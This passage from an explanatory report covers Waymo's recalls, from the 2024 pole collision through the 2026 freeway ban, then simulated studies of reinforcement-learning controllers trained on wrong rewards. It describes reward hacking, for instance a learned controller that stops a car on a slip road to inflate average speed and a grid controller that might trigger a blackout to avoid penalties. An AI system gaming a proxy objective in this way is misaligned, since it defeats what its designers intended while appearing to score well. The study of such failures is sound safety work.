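The car in Phoenix was pulling over at low speed with no passengers. The collision damaged the car but hurt nobody. In its filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

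1. A pole or similar permanent object stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
2. The perception system gave the object a low damage score.
3. The object was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the object would have made the car steer away.

The first and last conditions help explain how a wrong score could go unnoticed. If the map had a hard edge around a pole, or a rubbish bin stood beside it, the car would keep clear of the pole regardless of its score. The recall covered software and maps going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for two years before this collision.

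Between 29 May and 3 June, Waymo updated the software in all 672 affected cars to improve their response to poles. It also added hard road edges to the map, and every car was using the new map by 6 June. The map protects a car even if the damage score is wrong, but only at poles that the mapmakers have marked, so cars still rely on the software at other poles.

Waymo described the map repair as making the map meet its own specifications near poles, so the missing edge was a configuration error. The low score is harder to classify because Waymo did not disclose how it was produced. It would be a specification error if engineers had written a table of scores and put poles too low, but if a neural network produced it, there may have been no written value for it to depart from. Waymo also did not disclose whether the update changed the score itself or how the planner used it.

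### School buses and the rule against blocking them

Waymo gave a fuller account of a wrong ranking in December 2025, when it recalled 3,067 cars over their behaviour near school buses. Drivers must normally stop and wait for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but some drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded away its stop arm.

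The software had features to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. As Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features had been in the software for some time. The trouble began only with a release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, while a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes concluded that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move.

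Not blocking a bus is a sensible aim, and it had apparently never conflicted with the duty to remain stopped before the software update. Every sensor was working when the conflict arose, whereas in the power-grid example with swapped penalty prices, a generator breakdown brought two aims into conflict. Engineers who checked only the new prediction method might have seen better predictions overall and missed how those predictions affected an old rule elsewhere in the program.

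Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. They deployed a fix between 5 and 17 November, outside the normal release schedule. The new software no longer prioritised moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

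The repair may not have been enough. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations, including one in which a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. At least five happened after Waymo told the district it had fixed the software, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district wrote its letter in November, when Waymo was still updating cars, so some of the five may have involved cars without the repair.

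That explanation does not cover what NHTSA found a year later. On 9 November 2026 it announced a "recall query" into 2,895 cars, an inquiry into whether a completed recall solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents under review had occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but citations undercount the problem, since the first case led to none. Schools were also closed for part of that period.

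The later incidents may have had other causes. In October 2025, when NHTSA opened its first investigation, it described to Waymo a car that came from a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. Changing one ranking would help in that case only if the ranking had caused the car to proceed. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an aggregator's summary, describes a case in January 2026 in which a car stopped behind a school bus but drove on after a remote agent wrongly confirmed that no children were present. If that account is right, the software could have followed the corrected ranking and still passed the bus because of the agent's mistake. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board has opened its own investigation of the cars' behaviour near school buses.

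### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Ten days after Waymo filed the school-bus recall, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic signals went dark across the city. Fortune reported that some Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and drivers had to swerve around them. One resident counted five Waymo cars at the junction outside his apartment.

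Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, as human drivers should. But a car could also request confirmation of its choice from the remote team before crossing. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post from three days after the outage, that it had adopted these checks out of caution when it first deployed the cars. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

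On 20 December, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, by Axios's count, or roughly seven crossings per car if all of them were on the road. The crossings caused a spike in confirmation requests and then a backlog. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

A queue can change from harmless to unmanageable quite abruptly. Suppose four remote workers are free to answer these requests and take 30 seconds over each, so that together they answer eight a minute. (All the figures in this example are invented.) In a small outage, Waymo's cars reach two dark signals a minute and ask for help at half of them. The workers receive one request a minute and answer it almost at once. In a citywide outage, the cars reach 20 dark signals a minute and still ask at half of them. Now ten requests arrive each minute, and the queue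 grows by

10 − 8 = 2 requests a minute.

After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait 120 ÷ 8 = 15 minutes. If the cars had sent requests at only one signal in three, fewer than seven a minute would have arrived and the workers could have kept up.

The real situation could have been worse than this, because a car that stops in a junction blocks the traffic behind it, perhaps including other robotaxis, and makes human drivers behave less predictably. Both effects can lead more robotaxis to request help. But a car already waiting for help sends no new requests from other junctions, which slows the growth of the queue.

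The rule that decides when a car asks for help is a priority value, since it weighs caution at one junction against keeping the road clear. At a single junction, asking is nearly always the safer choice, because a short wait does little harm. The harm depends on how many other cars are asking at the same time, which the rule apparently left out. Waymo conceded this when it wrote that it was changing the checks "to match our current scale". By that account, the fault was a specification error that emerged as the fleet grew. It was also a common-cause failure, because one substation fire made cars all over the city need help from the same few people.

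Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that some were blocking emergency vehicles, and asked to have them removed. HeadTopics reports that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes and that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved manually, but it names no source for either figure.

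### What critics made of the backlog

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He worried most about an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis might block the roads that rescuers need. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, thought the situation was foreseeable. "California loses power all the time," she told Axios. San Francisco's transport and fire chiefs had reported dozens of stalled robotaxis before the state approved the commercial service in 2023.

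The outage also disrupted mobile networks, and several experts suspected at first that the cars had lost contact with the remote team. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, listed this and two other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. He noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who answered requests in the order they arrived might release a car that had nowhere to go. Waymo's later explanation, which Smith added to his article, fits an overloaded team best. Waymo did not report how many requests it received, how many staff were working or how long the cars waited, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from the backlog and how much from lost connections.

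Smith also questioned whether such cars should be called fully independent. Under the engineering standard that classifies automated vehicles, a level 4 car must be able to reach a reasonably safe state without human help. Smith thinks level 3 may be the right label for a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for advice in a way that a human driver would not. He wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop.

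Waymo's fix was to give the cars information about regional outages, so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively and presumably ask staff for help less often. This should shorten the queue of requests in another blackout. The change also removes a human check at some junctions, and the risk depends on how often staff had been correcting the cars' mistakes, which Waymo did not publish. Waymo also promised better emergency plans with the city, which would matter more after an earthquake, when cars could need help with damaged roads as well as traffic signals.

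### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but it only slowed and carried on. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because, on faster roads, they might "slow but not stop" for such water, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

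The perception system had underrated the pole in Phoenix, but in San Antonio it detected the danger and the car responded too weakly. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for a shallow puddle, since a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind, but it doesn't help in deep water, where even a slow car can lose control. The planner may have given too much weight to the risk of stopping. Or the perception system may have reported only a small chance that the water was deep, in which case slowing down was the right response to a wrong estimate. Waymo's phrase "potentially untraversable" is consistent with both explanations.

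Waymo's first repair did not change this response. On the day of the incident, the company used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, so that they were less likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road. The Next Web (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it had "identified an area of improvement". In its filing, Waymo promised a final remedy later, and NHTSA reminded the company that it still had to describe one.

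### Closed freeway lanes, April to June 2026

Waymo's next recall followed incidents in freeway work zones. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had made changes. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes where work was under way.

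Elliot Slade, a passenger in the Bay Area that month, said his car sped up when it reached a construction zone, while police were chasing it. "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge," he said in an interview reported in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

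In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the May incidents to software that wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first "and/or" did not recognise the work zone. If a car recognised the zone, it entered because its software ranked another hazard as worse. A car that did not recognise the zone treated the closed lane as an ordinary empty one, so no ranking of hazards could have kept it out.

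An example with invented figures illustrates the second fault. Where a lane closes, traffic squeezes into the remaining lanes, and vehicles brake and merge at close range. If a planner assigns a penalty of 30 points to passing very close to a merging lorry and 20 to driving between cones, it will drive between the cones, into space that looks empty. The same penalties would do no harm on an open freeway, because there would be no cones to cross. Waymo has not explained which hazards its cars were avoiding.

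A car must both recognise a construction zone and rank it correctly against other hazards, and Waymo tried to fix both. When it first filed the recall, on 17 June, it promised only to improve performance around construction zones. In an amended filing on 2 July, it said the new software recognised the zones better, slowed the car when it might be in one, and was able to "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards". Waymo probably would not have changed the ranking if recognition had been the only problem. It also improved its advance information about planned closures and arranged for more remote help.

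The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo began sending out the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update four days later. A company spokesperson stressed that Waymo had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and had told the regulators itself, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026).

### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo's cars were soon entering closed freeway lanes again after the repair. The company counted eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to overtake police who were driving slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. It moved briefly onto the shoulder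 before an officer blocked it.

Waymo narrowed its freeway service on 6 November so that its cars would encounter fewer closures. Three days later, three more cars drove through lanes that crews had coned off for roadworks, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo says none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. Still, the last three weaken the case for relying on such restrictions, which can keep cars away only from closures that the company knows about or expects.

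California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The order covered Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department called the driving an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*) and found that earlier corrections had not stopped the incursions. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

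In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter quotes Waymo calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept after 13 similar entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn. Cars running the same software can all misread a closure in the same way, which would explain why seven entered on a single day in May.

To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has given no date for a decision. Meanwhile, Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

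On 19 November Waymo filed two new recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. By 30 November Waymo had no final remedy for that recall, and its interim remedy was to suspend freeway trips. Waymo described the filings as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

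### The officer who disappeared from view

The other recall of 19 November concerns people who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something temporarily hid the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, reports that on 8 May 2026 the car stopped when an officer waved it to a stop, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

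A human driver would assume that the order still applied. The German grid controller of January 2019 had the opposite fault to the car's, because it kept using a measurement long after the real value had changed. Any controller needs a rule for how long to rely on each kind of information once updates stop. An officer's order to stop should last until someone cancels it or the car gets other guidance, but an order to go may be out of date within seconds.

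Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall and before most people heard of the defect. The repair for the autumn's other recall ended all freeway trips for passengers.

### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo's main answer to its critics is that its cars crash less often than people do. It claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, over the miles its cars have driven without a human at the wheel. At the time of the school-bus recall, BGR reported earlier figures of 91% and 80%, along with 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians.

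If these figures are roughly right, the cars prevent many injuries, and judging them by their recalls alone would be a mistake. But the figures come from the company and depend on the human drivers it chooses for comparison. A fair benchmark has to match the robotaxis' roads, speeds and conditions, since crashes on a city street at 25 mph differ from those on a rural highway. Waymo says its human benchmarks are statistically comparable.

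The crash rate also reveals little about the faults in these recalls. The 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes caused no collisions, so they left the rate exactly where it was. Even a dangerous weakness can disappear in an average. Suppose that human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of them in a freeway work zone, and that robotaxis have five over the same distance, three of them in work zones. The robotaxis would be 95% safer overall and three times as dangerous to road crews. (These numbers are invented, and proof by mileage has further limits when the dangerous situations are rare.)

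NHTSA and the California department have independently assessed particular kinds of behaviour in Waymo's driving, but not its overall crash rate. Both found that problems continued after a repair. Waymo's overall crash rate could still be low, but regulators have good reason to act on these problems anyway, because avoiding crashes elsewhere does not make a work crew safer.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says that the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked vehicle, that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a considerably higher speed. HeadTopics reports minor injuries. Waymo's comparison covers only braking, so it cannot settle whether the car should have been driving more cautiously so close to a school, which NHTSA is investigating.

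### What the filings leave out

NHTSA's recall form has a space for the cause of the defect. In the filings on the pole, the school buses, the flooded road and the spring work zones, Waymo left it blank or entered "NR", which stands for "not reported". The descriptions of the defects give some clues, but each fits more than one kind of fault:

| Recall | What Waymo disclosed | One possible fault | Another possible fault |
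|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 2024 | The damage score was low | A learned component misjudged the pole | Engineers set the score too low by hand |
| School buses, 2025 | A new prediction method led cars to think they were blocking a priority vehicle | The prediction was wrong | The prediction was right, but the rule should not have outranked the stop |
| Flooded road, 2026 | The car detected the water and only slowed | It underestimated the depth | The planner ranked stopping as too risky |
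| Work zones, spring 2026 | Wrong priority, missed zone, or both | Perception missed the closure | The planner ranked other hazards above it |

The school-bus recall is the only one of the four in which Waymo linked the behaviour to a particular software change. But Waymo did not reveal whether the prediction method was a neural network or, if it was, what the network had learned to predict about a stopped bus.

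The missing information affects how anyone should check a repair. An engineer can compare a written ranking before and after a change and test the cases where the order differs. If Waymo instead retrained a network, the new version might handle cones better and something else worse, so Waymo would have to rerun a much wider set of tests. If the planner itself learned to choose paths, the mistake might be in the reward function used to train it. In a network that both perceives and plans, there may be no single point where a missed cone turns into a wrong priority.

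After the San Francisco outage, Smith had asked Waymo to explain what happened in each incident and why, including what it did not yet know. NHTSA's recall query may produce part of such an explanation, since the regulator has set out to identify what caused the school-bus incidents that followed the repair.

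## Experiments with learned controllers given the wrong objective

Waymo did not disclose in its filings whether its cars' wrong priorities came from written rules or from training. In a simulator, researchers can choose a wrong objective, train a controller on it and compare its behavior with what they wanted. They have done this with merging cars and traffic signals, and have also tested learned controllers with broken detectors and disconnected power lines. All the experiments in this section were simulated, and there is much less evidence from real streets and grids.

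### A reward that holds back an ambulance

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each step the controller receives measurements, such as the number of cars in each lane, and chooses an action, such as changing the lights. A reward function then scores the outcome, and this score is the only information the controller gets about what its designers want. Over many simulated hours, training adjusts the controller towards actions that earn a higher total score, usually with later scores counting slightly less.

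For a traffic signal, the reward in each second might be

−(*q* + *w* × *a*),

where *q* is the number of queued cars, *a* is the number of ambulances held at a red light and *w* is a weight. Added up over time, this penalises every second that a car waits by 1 and every second that an ambulance waits by *w*. A designer might reasonably decide that an ambulance matters as much as ten cars and set *w* to 10.

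Suppose an ambulance reaches a red light on a side street. If the controller changes the lights at once, the ambulance waits 5 seconds but traffic on the main road has to stop. If the controller lets the main road clear first, the ambulance waits 40 seconds. With invented figures for the cars' total waiting time, the penalties are:

| Main road | *w* | Change the lights now | Hold the ambulance | Lower penalty |
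|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 10 | 100 + 50 = 150 | 20 + 400 = 420 | Change now |
| Busy | 10 | 600 + 50 = 650 | 100 + 400 = 500 | Hold |
| Busy | 20 | 600 + 100 = 700 | 100 + 800 = 900 | Change now |
| Jammed | 20 | 1,200 + 100 = 1,300 | 100 + 800 = 900 | Hold |

With a weight of 10, the controller lets the ambulance through on a quiet road but holds it on a busy one, so an engineer who tested it at night would find nothing wrong. On the busy road, the controller lets the ambulance through only when *w* is above 500 ÷ 35, or about 14.3. Even a weight of 20 fails when the road is jammed.

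Many published controllers have no reward term for ambulances. *C²T* (2026), a paper on coordinating signals with vehicles, describes the usual reward as a handcrafted proxy for congestion, commonly based on the difference between the numbers of vehicles entering and leaving the junction. That reward counts an ambulance the same as any other vehicle, as if *w* were 1.

### Weighted sums and strict rankings

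Under a strict ranking, the controller would compare the ambulance's delay first and consider the cars only to break a tie. Since 5 seconds is less than 40, it would change the lights in all four rows, however many cars had to stop.

A large enough weight can have the same effect when the traffic has a known limit. In the jammed case, changing the lights adds 1,100 seconds to the cars' delay and saves the ambulance 35, so any weight above 31.4 would be enough. But if the same disruption saved the ambulance only one second, the weight would have to exceed 1,100. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that there is generally no straightforward way to write a single score that never rewards a controller for putting the lesser aim first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single score can represent the designers' preferences, so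 the controller needs an ordered list of scores.

A controller that followed a strict ranking literally would stop all traffic on a main road to save an ambulance a tenth of a second. In a learned controller, the second aim would rarely count, because it matters only when options tie on the first, and estimates of future delay are almost never exactly equal. Designers can set a threshold, for example by treating any ambulance delay under 5 seconds as good enough, but the threshold is another value they can get wrong. Strict rankings also make training harder. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods lacked theoretical guarantees and that some failed to reach the goal at all.

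### The car that stopped merging

In the best-known experiment on wrong rewards in traffic, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*) simulated a highway full of human-like drivers, with a few self-driving cars trying to join from a slip road. A learned controller set the self-driving cars' acceleration, using the positions and speeds of those cars and their nearest neighbours.

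The researchers wanted short journeys and gentle acceleration (the true reward), but they trained the controller on a proxy reward, a similar-looking substitute that used average speed instead of journey time. Small neural networks learned to merge the self-driving car onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. The many cars on the highway then kept their speed, which raised the average even though the stopped car never finished its journey.

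The arithmetic is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Twenty cars are driving at 30 metres per second and one wants to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 27, so the average speed is 27 and a 3-kilometre trip takes 111 seconds. If it waits on the slip road, the average is (20 × 30 + 0) ÷ 21, or 28.6, which the proxy scores as an improvement. But if the car is stuck for ten minutes before making the trip, the average journey takes

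(20 × 100 + 700) ÷ 21 ≈ 129 seconds.

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in four settings: traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and a video game. They varied network size by factors of 100 to 10,000. Five of the proxies worsened results on the true reward. In four of those five, performance fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size, and the behaviour became qualitatively different, as when the car stopped merging. This change was hard to predict from the behaviour of smaller networks.

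Three of the four sudden changes occurred in traffic. One came from the speed proxy, one from measuring speed only near the merge and one from penalising lane changes too lightly. Penalising acceleration too lightly caused no such harm, so a wrong weight does not always matter. Kinds of capability other than size also mattered. When the researchers let the traffic controller set its acceleration more precisely, its proxy score stayed about the same but its true score fell.

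A designer cannot rule out harm by checking that the proxy and the true reward usually rise and fall together. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two in most of their cases, including some where training on the proxy did harm. The speed proxy was the exception, with a negative correlation.

### Wrong rewards in recent traffic and grid studies

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied traffic signals rather than merging cars. It trained signal controllers on ordinary congestion rewards and then scored them on a different, hidden objective. The tests used simulated copies of ten road networks in the United States, Germany and China, each with 1 to 16 signals. Depending on the test, the hidden objective gave most weight to efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness between approaches to the junction. In every network and test, these controllers scored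 lower than controllers trained directly on the hidden objective.

The researchers then tried three ways of adjusting the reward using only the total hidden score for each simulated hour. Two typically made the controller perform worse than making no adjustment. The third, which estimated the hidden weights, did better, but it kept the original controller as a fallback, so it could not have done worse than that controller.

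Al Rafi and colleagues also made a mistake in one of their own rewards. Their first fairness objective penalised long queues and differences in the number of vehicles served on each approach. If one approach serves 400 cars in an hour and another serves 300, the difference is 100. In a gridlock almost no cars get through, so the approaches might serve 3 and 2, a difference of only 1. A controller that left traffic gridlocked therefore scored better than a fair one. The researchers noticed this and added a penalty for waiting time, which is far larger in a gridlock.

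The corrected fairness objective still gave no weight to near-collisions, in which a car comes within 1.5 seconds of hitting the one ahead. At a single junction in Tempe, Arizona, a controller trained directly on this objective cut the gap between approaches from 340 vehicles to 22, while average travel time rose only from 159 to 162 seconds. But near-collisions rose from 259 to 840. An aim left out of the objective can therefore get much worse while the weighted ones look fine. This was one run at one junction, and near-collisions fell in several other networks, so the result does not show that fairness and safety generally conflict.

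Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the designers' reward is wrong and try to limit the damage. Their method trains the controller to do well under the worst possible true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. In practice, the controller earns the proxy reward minus a penalty for behaving differently from a trusted reference controller. They tested the method on the merging cars and four other tasks. The resulting controllers had better worst-case scores than those from an earlier method that relies on a single proxy. However, the designers must guess the correlation, and it constrains the true reward only in situations that the reference controller encounters, so it would not help a controller learn how to treat ambulances if the reference controller never encountered one.

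The reward in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) encourages a controller to keep the power grid running and penalises overloaded lines and grid collapse. If the collapse penalty were too small relative to the overload penalty, a controller could learn to crash the grid early. Suppose, with invented figures, that it loses 1 point for each five-minute step with an overloaded line and 50 points for a blackout, which ends the simulation. If it expects overloads in each of the next 200 steps, it would lose 200 points by carrying on and 50 by causing a blackout immediately. The researchers keep their safety limits out of the reward and use a separate monitor to enforce them while the controller runs.

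### Traffic signals with broken detectors

A correct reward does not protect a controller from bad measurements. Traffic signals commonly count cars with wire loops buried in the road, and a broken loop may report zero. The controller then gets the same reading from a full lane as from an empty one, so the hardware fault in effect reduces the lane's priority for a green light to zero.

Detector faults are common. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors, in which 25% reported no data and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average.

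In an early experiment, described in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) simulated one four-way junction with traffic counts from a real weekday morning. With every detector working, the average trip took 202 seconds under the learned controller, compared with 341 under a fixed timing plan and 300 under a conventional signal that responds to detectors. They then made detectors fail at random and report zero, so that about 16% were out of action at any time. A controller trained without such failures became very unreliable, while one trained with them coped much better.

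Rodrigues and Azevedo also compared ordinary training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any one input. In the hardest test, each failure removed all the information about one direction of traffic and lasted a long time. Even after training on these failures, trips took 437 seconds with the ordinary network, much worse than with the fixed plan, and 281 seconds with the network trained using dropout.

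Their paper also has a sign error in its reward formula. The formula subtracts the previous queue from the current one, so a controller that maximised it would make queues longer. The good results suggest that the program itself used the correct sign.

*Sim2Signal* reports a wider test with less encouraging results. Al Rafi and colleagues gave each lane's detector a fixed probability of failing, and a failed detector read zero for the whole simulated hour. They compared an ordinary learned controller with one whose training had included failed detectors, noisy counts and detectors with a short range. The table gives average travel times in seconds for the five networks with more than one signal when each detector had a 20% chance of failing.

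| Network | Ordinary, all detectors working | Ordinary, 20% failure | Trained on faults, 20% failure | Fixed timing plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 16 signals | 82 | 90 | 235 | 133 |
| Bullhead City, 3 signals | 145 | 458 | 253 | 194 |
| Cologne, 3 signals | 71 | 82 | 242 | 169 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 signals | 83 | 109 | 440 | 107 |
| Hangzhou, 16 signals | 359 | 450 | 1,041 | 559 |

Training on faults helped in Bullhead City and made results worse in the other four. Across all ten networks, it helped in three. The fixed plan needs no detectors, so detector failures cannot affect it. At a failure rate of 20%, the ordinary learned controller still beat the fixed plan in seven of the ten networks, but at 50% in only four.

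When the researchers instead added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 to the vehicle counts, training on faults helped in eight of the ten networks. At a single junction in Bullhead City, the noise raised the ordinary controller's average travel time from 127 seconds to 1,448, and training on faults reduced it to about 135. Another method tried to estimate the true counts before passing them to the controller. It helped in nine networks with this noise but in only three with 20% of detectors dead, and in one of those three by less than a second. A likely reason is that noisy counts still contain some information about the real traffic, whereas a zero from a dead detector looks like an empty lane.

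Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree about dead detectors. Rodrigues and Azevedo trained and tested their controller on the same kind of failure at one junction, and repeated each experiment ten times. Al Rafi and colleagues mixed three kinds of fault in training, which may have led the controller to give less weight to working detectors. They also ran each test with a single random seed, so chance affected the results. In Cologne's three-signal network, trips under the ordinary controller took 144 seconds with a 5% failure rate but only 82 seconds with 20%, presumably because of which detectors happened to fail.

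Written rules did not reliably handle faults better than learned controllers. Al Rafi and colleagues also tested a simple rule that gives green to the direction with the largest build-up of cars. In Bullhead City, under the noise that severely impaired the learned controller, trips took only 130 seconds with the rule. But with 20% of detectors dead in Cologne's three-signal network, trips took 1,353 seconds with the rule, compared with 82 seconds with the learned controller.

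Missing or dead detectors can corrupt the reward as well as the measurements. If a controller keeps learning after installation and its reward depends on queue lengths, a dead detector that registers no queue in a neglected lane causes the controller to be rewarded for the neglect. Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data*, studied networks where some junctions have no sensors. One of their methods estimates both the traffic and the reward at those junctions. They report that it outperformed conventional control in simulation, but a controller trained this way is partly optimizing an estimated reward, which may be wrong.

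### Grid controllers with broken lines

Grid experiments routinely simulate hardware faults by disconnecting lines. In *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard tests, a controller has to keep a simulated grid running for a month in five-minute steps (8,640 over 30 days). The controller can reconnect lines, rearrange substations and change the output of power stations. Some lines go out of service for maintenance, and others disconnect at random.

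*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes how the random outages work. An "opponent" program disconnects a line from a fixed list, the simulator restores it after a set time, and a waiting period follows before the next outage. The researchers used two small test grids, the larger with 1,004 scenarios of 28 days each.

A controller trained and scored on the same list of lines may score well even if it has learned to handle outages only on those lines. The waiting period also spaces the outages out, whereas the tornadoes in South Australia damaged three lines within 41 seconds. A realistic test would include closely spaced outages that were absent from training.

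Missing measurements have received less attention than line outages. In the German incident of January 2019, the power lines were intact but the controller relied on frozen readings of their flow. A learned controller could handle thousands of simulated line outages and still fail in that situation, because ordinary line-outage tests give it correct measurements of the damaged grid.

### Priorities that nobody wrote down

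Engineers could find and correct California's wrong export ranking because it depended on two prices they could compare. A reviewer could also read a learned controller's reward function and question a weight of 10 for ambulances. But the priority the controller actually applies results from thousands or millions of network parameters, none of which represents "ambulance before cars". To find that priority, an engineer has to observe what the controller does in many situations.

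Pan and colleagues tried to automate such a check by comparing the actions of an unknown controller with those of a trusted one. Each of their three main detectors did well on some tasks but scored below 60% on at least one. Guessing would score 50%.

A learned controller's priority can also change when nobody has edited the reward, unlike a table entry, which keeps its value until someone changes it. In the merging experiment, a larger network trained on the same proxy stopped instead of merging. Al Rafi and colleagues warn that their training simulator varies slightly between runs, so a controller retrained with identical settings will come close to the published results but not match them exactly. Such a small difference could matter where two actions have nearly equal scores.

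A priority value in a table also stays the same on an ordinary day and in an emergency, while a learned priority depends on the situation and on how often training included it. Controllers in *Sim2Signal* train for at most 500 simulated hours, including preparation. If an ambulance arrived once every 100 hours, training would include about five, perhaps none of them in a traffic jam with a broken detector. The controller would then have to extrapolate to that combination from other cases, even if *w* were perfectly chosen.

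### Evidence from real streets and grids

Simulators leave out some of the most important harms. Al Rafi and colleagues counted near-collisions because the simulator they used turns would-be crashes into emergency stops, and their benchmark includes no pedestrians. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) also points to a gap between controlled experiments and real conditions. The results are therefore better evidence of how a wrong reward or a failed detector can cause problems than of how often it would do so on a real street.

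Al Rafi and colleagues cite more realistic tests, including projects that calibrated a simulation to one real site and others that connected commercial signal hardware to simulated traffic. Because these projects tested a whole system at once, it is hard to tell which precaution helped. The field data on failed detectors are solid, but they do not show how a learned controller responds to the failures. *RL2Grid* notes that human grid operators still rearrange the network by hand, drawing on past experience.

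None of these studies reports a real accident or blackout caused by a wrong reward function.

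## Why reviews and tests missed these errors

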